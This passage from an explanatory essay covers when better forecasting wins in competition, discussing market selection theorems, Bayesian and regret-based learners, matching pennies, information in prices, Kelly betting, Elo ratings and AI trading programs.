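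Blume and Easley extended the result in a 2006 theorem. It assumes complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome, and limits on how large the whole economy can grow. Under these assumptions, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives, but accurate beliefs do. Suppose every trader has a different fixed belief about the chance of an event. Over an endless run of such events, each trader thinks the sequences the others expect are practically impossible, and so sells the others any claim to wealth in those sequences. Only a trader with the correct belief keeps any wealth in the sequence that happens.

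If traders differ in patience as well as accuracy, the more accurate one can lose. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index:

ln β − D.

Here D is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth, and β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience. For traders with logarithmic preferences, β is also the share of wealth they reinvest each round. Any trader whose index is below the market's highest eventually loses everything.

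Suppose the trader who believes 54% spends 5% of their wealth each round, while the trader who believes 50% spends 4.5%. Their indexes are −0.0515 and −0.0511, so the less accurate trader ends up with all the money. The extra 0.5% of their wealth that this trader saves each round slightly outweighs their lower accuracy.

Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. If overly optimistic traders push up the price of an asset and nobody can bet directly against them, accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less. Their share of wealth then shrinks towards zero. Coury and Sciubba (2009) found that in incomplete markets, traders with a range of beliefs can survive however patient they are, including some who never learn the truth. Massari shows that in economies with very many different traders, attitudes to risk can also affect survival, and the market sometimes selects against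 traders with correct beliefs.

The theorems also assume that a fixed group of traders lives forever. In the example above, someone who made one important bet a month would need 83 years to complete the 1,000 rounds. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a model in which traders die and new ones arrive. In it, accurate traders die before their advantage has had time to make them rich, and the richest traders at any moment are those whose bold bets happened to succeed.

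Traders often disagree because they have seen different evidence, and they try to infer from prices what others know. Most of these results leave this case out. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, write that economists know little about selection among such traders. The best result they could cite was an elaborate example in which better-informed traders drive out less-informed ones under some conditions.

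### Good learners that still lose

The traders so far have had fixed beliefs, but a trading program can learn as it trades. Computer scientists often judge such programs by regret, which is how far their total logarithmic growth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero, and the program is successful by the usual standard.

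Easley and colleagues show that a negligible shortfall per round is not enough in a competition. Apart from any difference in starting wealth, the logarithm of the wealth ratio between two traders equals the difference between their regrets. Suppose that after T rounds one trader has a regret of ln T and the other 2 ln T. Both shortfalls are negligible per round, but the first trader is now T times richer, or 1,000 times richer after 1,000 rounds, and the second's share of the wealth keeps shrinking towards zero.

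A learner can do better than either program if it starts with a short list of possible models that includes the true one, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, and it eventually takes almost all the wealth from any program whose regret keeps growing.

But if the true model is missing from the list, the advantage reverses. Suppose the learner considers only probabilities of 50% and 54% when the true probability is 55%. It settles on 54% and loses about 0.0002 nats per round forever. A learner that starts by considering every probability makes larger mistakes early on but typically overtakes it after about 20,000 rounds. Small random errors in applying Bayes' rule can ruin the first learner in the same way.

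A Bayesian learner is also in danger when the environment changes. After a long run of evidence for one model, it may have almost ruled out the model that has just become true, and it can take a very long time to favor that model. Easley and colleagues propose keeping every model's weight from falling too low. They also propose running a more cautious learner alongside the Bayesian one and switching to the cautious learner if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

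### Rivals who make themselves unpredictable

The bettors above compete to predict an event that none of them can influence. When a competitor has to predict a rival's move instead, the rival can deliberately reduce how accurate any prediction of it can be.

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. One player wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Even a child using this strategy would therefore break even on average against any superintelligence that could not predict or influence the toss.

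The child has to randomise well. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, an opponent who knows this can win an average of 2 cents a round. After 10,000 rounds the opponent would be $200 ahead on average, with a 98% chance of being ahead.

Even a random player is predictable in one sense, because the opponent can learn that the chance of heads is 50%. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that perfectly rational players may be unable to learn even such probabilities. Their example replaces the dollar with prizes, including an ice cream cone, a milk shake and a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other player likes it.

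A strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Suppose that after ten rounds, player B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that player A will choose heads. B's two choices would be equally good only if B's preferences put the break-even point at exactly 12.7%. B could have reached only finitely many forecasts after ten rounds, while the break-even point could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact match is zero. The same holds in every other round, so players who think only about the current round will never randomise.

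If both players predicted well, each would know which side the other was about to choose. The one about to lose would then switch, making the other's prediction wrong. So at least one player must be predicting badly in almost every round. Legg's sequence similarly does the opposite of whatever a predictor guesses, but here each player is trying to predict the other.

Players who plan ahead could use more complicated strategies, and most of Foster and Young's proof deals with such players. They consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose randomly among all their moves. Small random changes to the payoffs, drawn once at the start, give each player private tastes. The players may give the future any weight less than the present's, and may learn from past moves by any rule. If the payoff changes are small enough,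 then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared gap between that player's forecast probabilities and the rival's true ones never shrinks to zero.

The result depends on players always taking the better option, however slight its advantage. A player willing to give up a tiny expected gain could randomise anyway, and a rival could then learn the probabilities. An outsider can sometimes find regularities even when the players cannot. With some simple learning rules, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium shares, although neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

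### Information that shows in the price

Traders can also erode one another's advantage without trying to hide anything. When someone with good news about a company buys its shares, the price rises, and others can infer the good news from the price. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that when information is costly, a market with perfectly informative prices has no equilibrium. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, nobody would pay to become informed, but if nobody were informed, the first person to buy information could profit from it.

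Their solution is to add noise. In their model, the return on an asset has one part that anyone can learn by paying a cost c and another that nobody can observe. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so uninformed traders who see a high price cannot tell whether it reflects good news or a small supply. People keep buying information until informed traders are no better off than uninformed ones, after paying for it. If some traders but not all of them are informed at that point, then

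(error variance using the price) / (error variance using the information) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the uninformed traders' error variance is about 10.5% higher than the informed traders'. If information becomes ten times cheaper, the figure falls to about 1%.

This formula describes how much of an advantage research can give in the market. The advantage shrinks when information gets cheaper, because more people buy the information and their trades reveal it to everyone else. More random variation in supply leaves the ratio unchanged, because it attracts enough extra informed traders to make the price as informative as before. The unobservable part of the return sets a minimum error for everyone, and competition brings the error of uninformed forecasts close to that minimum whenever information is cheap.

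A less accurate trader can also learn from the price directly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction of the amount Kelly's rule recommends is equivalent to averaging one's belief with the market's. Someone who stakes half as much acts as if the truth lies halfway between their belief and the price. Someone who accepts the price completely makes no bets and loses nothing. In theory, rational traders who know that all their rivals are rational should do this. The weaker of the bettors who believed 54% and 50% is therefore ruined only if they keep betting. Investors can leave a market, but a country under attack or a company losing its customers may be unable to withdraw.

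### Tic-tac-toe and chess

In some games, being more intelligent than an opponent gives no advantage. Competent tic-tac-toe players already play perfectly, so extra intelligence doesn't help them. In matching pennies, even a player who understands nothing about strategy can choose by tossing a coin, which leaves the opponent nothing to predict.

In chess, even the best human players make mistakes that a stronger player can exploit. The usual rating system, named after Arpad Elo, turns a difference in skill into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

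1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

If there were no draws, a player with a 100-point Elo advantage would win a single game 64% of the time and a 25-game match about 93% of the time. With a 10-point advantage, the player would win the match only about 56% of the time.

Chess also lets a player build up an edge within one game. Players make dozens of moves, and each move changes the position they face next, so a slightly better choice can make several later ones easier. A player can win without predicting the whole game, as long as the opponent makes larger or more frequent mistakes. A game of tic-tac-toe has at most nine moves, and competent players make no mistakes, so neither player can build up an edge.

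### One decisive contest

The most important contests, such as a war or a race to control a new technology, may happen only once, and a bettor who gets only one round cannot rely on long-run growth. Kelly acknowledged that if betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the best strategy depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against the risk of losing everything. Kelly's rule also requires that gamblers can reinvest their winnings. Someone allowed to bet only one dollar a week should put it on the bet with the highest expected return.

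Weaker competitors have a reason to keep a contest short. Suppose someone has a 45% chance of winning each even-money bet and wants to double their money before running out. If they stake everything on one bet, they succeed 45% of the time. If they stake a tenth of their starting money each time, they succeed only about 12% of the time, because the stronger side's advantage builds up over repeated bets. A competitor who expects to lose a long contest should therefore look for a single gamble that could settle it.

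But a contest that happens once may contain many rounds. An election campaign includes thousands of decisions about where to spend money and what to say, and a war includes decisions about supplies, training and tactics. Being slightly better at each can make a large difference to the result, but only if the gains carry over from one decision to the next and the mistakes are largely independent. If a thousand decisions all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they can go wrong together, and the result then depends on luck almost as much as it would with a single decision.

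### A richer rival

In the betting model, starting wealth matters less than one might expect, because it adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the wealth ratio, while better forecasts add a little more every round. If the bettor who believes 50% starts with ten times as much money, the one who believes 54% typically catches up after about 480 rounds. Each further factor of ten adds another 480 rounds, so a thousandfold disadvantage takes about 1,440 to overcome.

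That calculation leaves out several things that money can buy, including research. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, argues that richer traders have more reason to acquire information because they have more to invest, so they tend to forecast better. If the richer bettor paid for research and raised their estimate from 50% to 54%, the poorer bettor would stop catching up.

The model also assumes that nobody is large enough to affect prices or eliminate a rival. A rich trader who buys heavily may push the price up, which limits their profit from good information. Outside financial markets, size can be much more useful, because a large competitor can eliminate a more accurate one before that accuracy has time to matter. A large company can cut its prices until a small competitor runs out of cash, and a large army can destroy a better-informed opponent.

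### The same tools on both sides

Many of a trading program's rivals are already programs. Easley and colleagues note that automated algorithms dominate trading on stock exchanges and are common in online advertising auctions and retail. An AI system that forecasts better than an unaided person may therefore have little advantage over its actual competitors, who can use AI too.

If the less accurate of our two bettors obtained the better bettor's forecasts, the ratio of their wealth would stop changing, but the lead already built would remain. That lead would typically be 1.6 to 1 after 100 rounds and about 120 to 1 after 1,000. The value of being first therefore depends on how many rounds take place before others catch up. A program that makes many independent trades a day could build a large lead in weeks, while a company that makes one major investment a year might gain almost nothing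 before its competitors had the same forecasts.

Trading costs can make a forecasting advantage worthless. Kelly also considered a track that keeps part of the money bettors stake. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1, but the track keeps 8% of each payout. The bettor who believes the chance of winning is 54% expects to receive 49.7 cents per ticket, so has no reason to buy one.

On the ForecastBench questions, the best AI system's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market price's. That gap is about nine times the difference between the two bettors, but it could be due to chance. Even if the advantage is real, a trader could profit from it only while other people would bet enough money on the other side, and each trade would move the price closer to the system's forecast.
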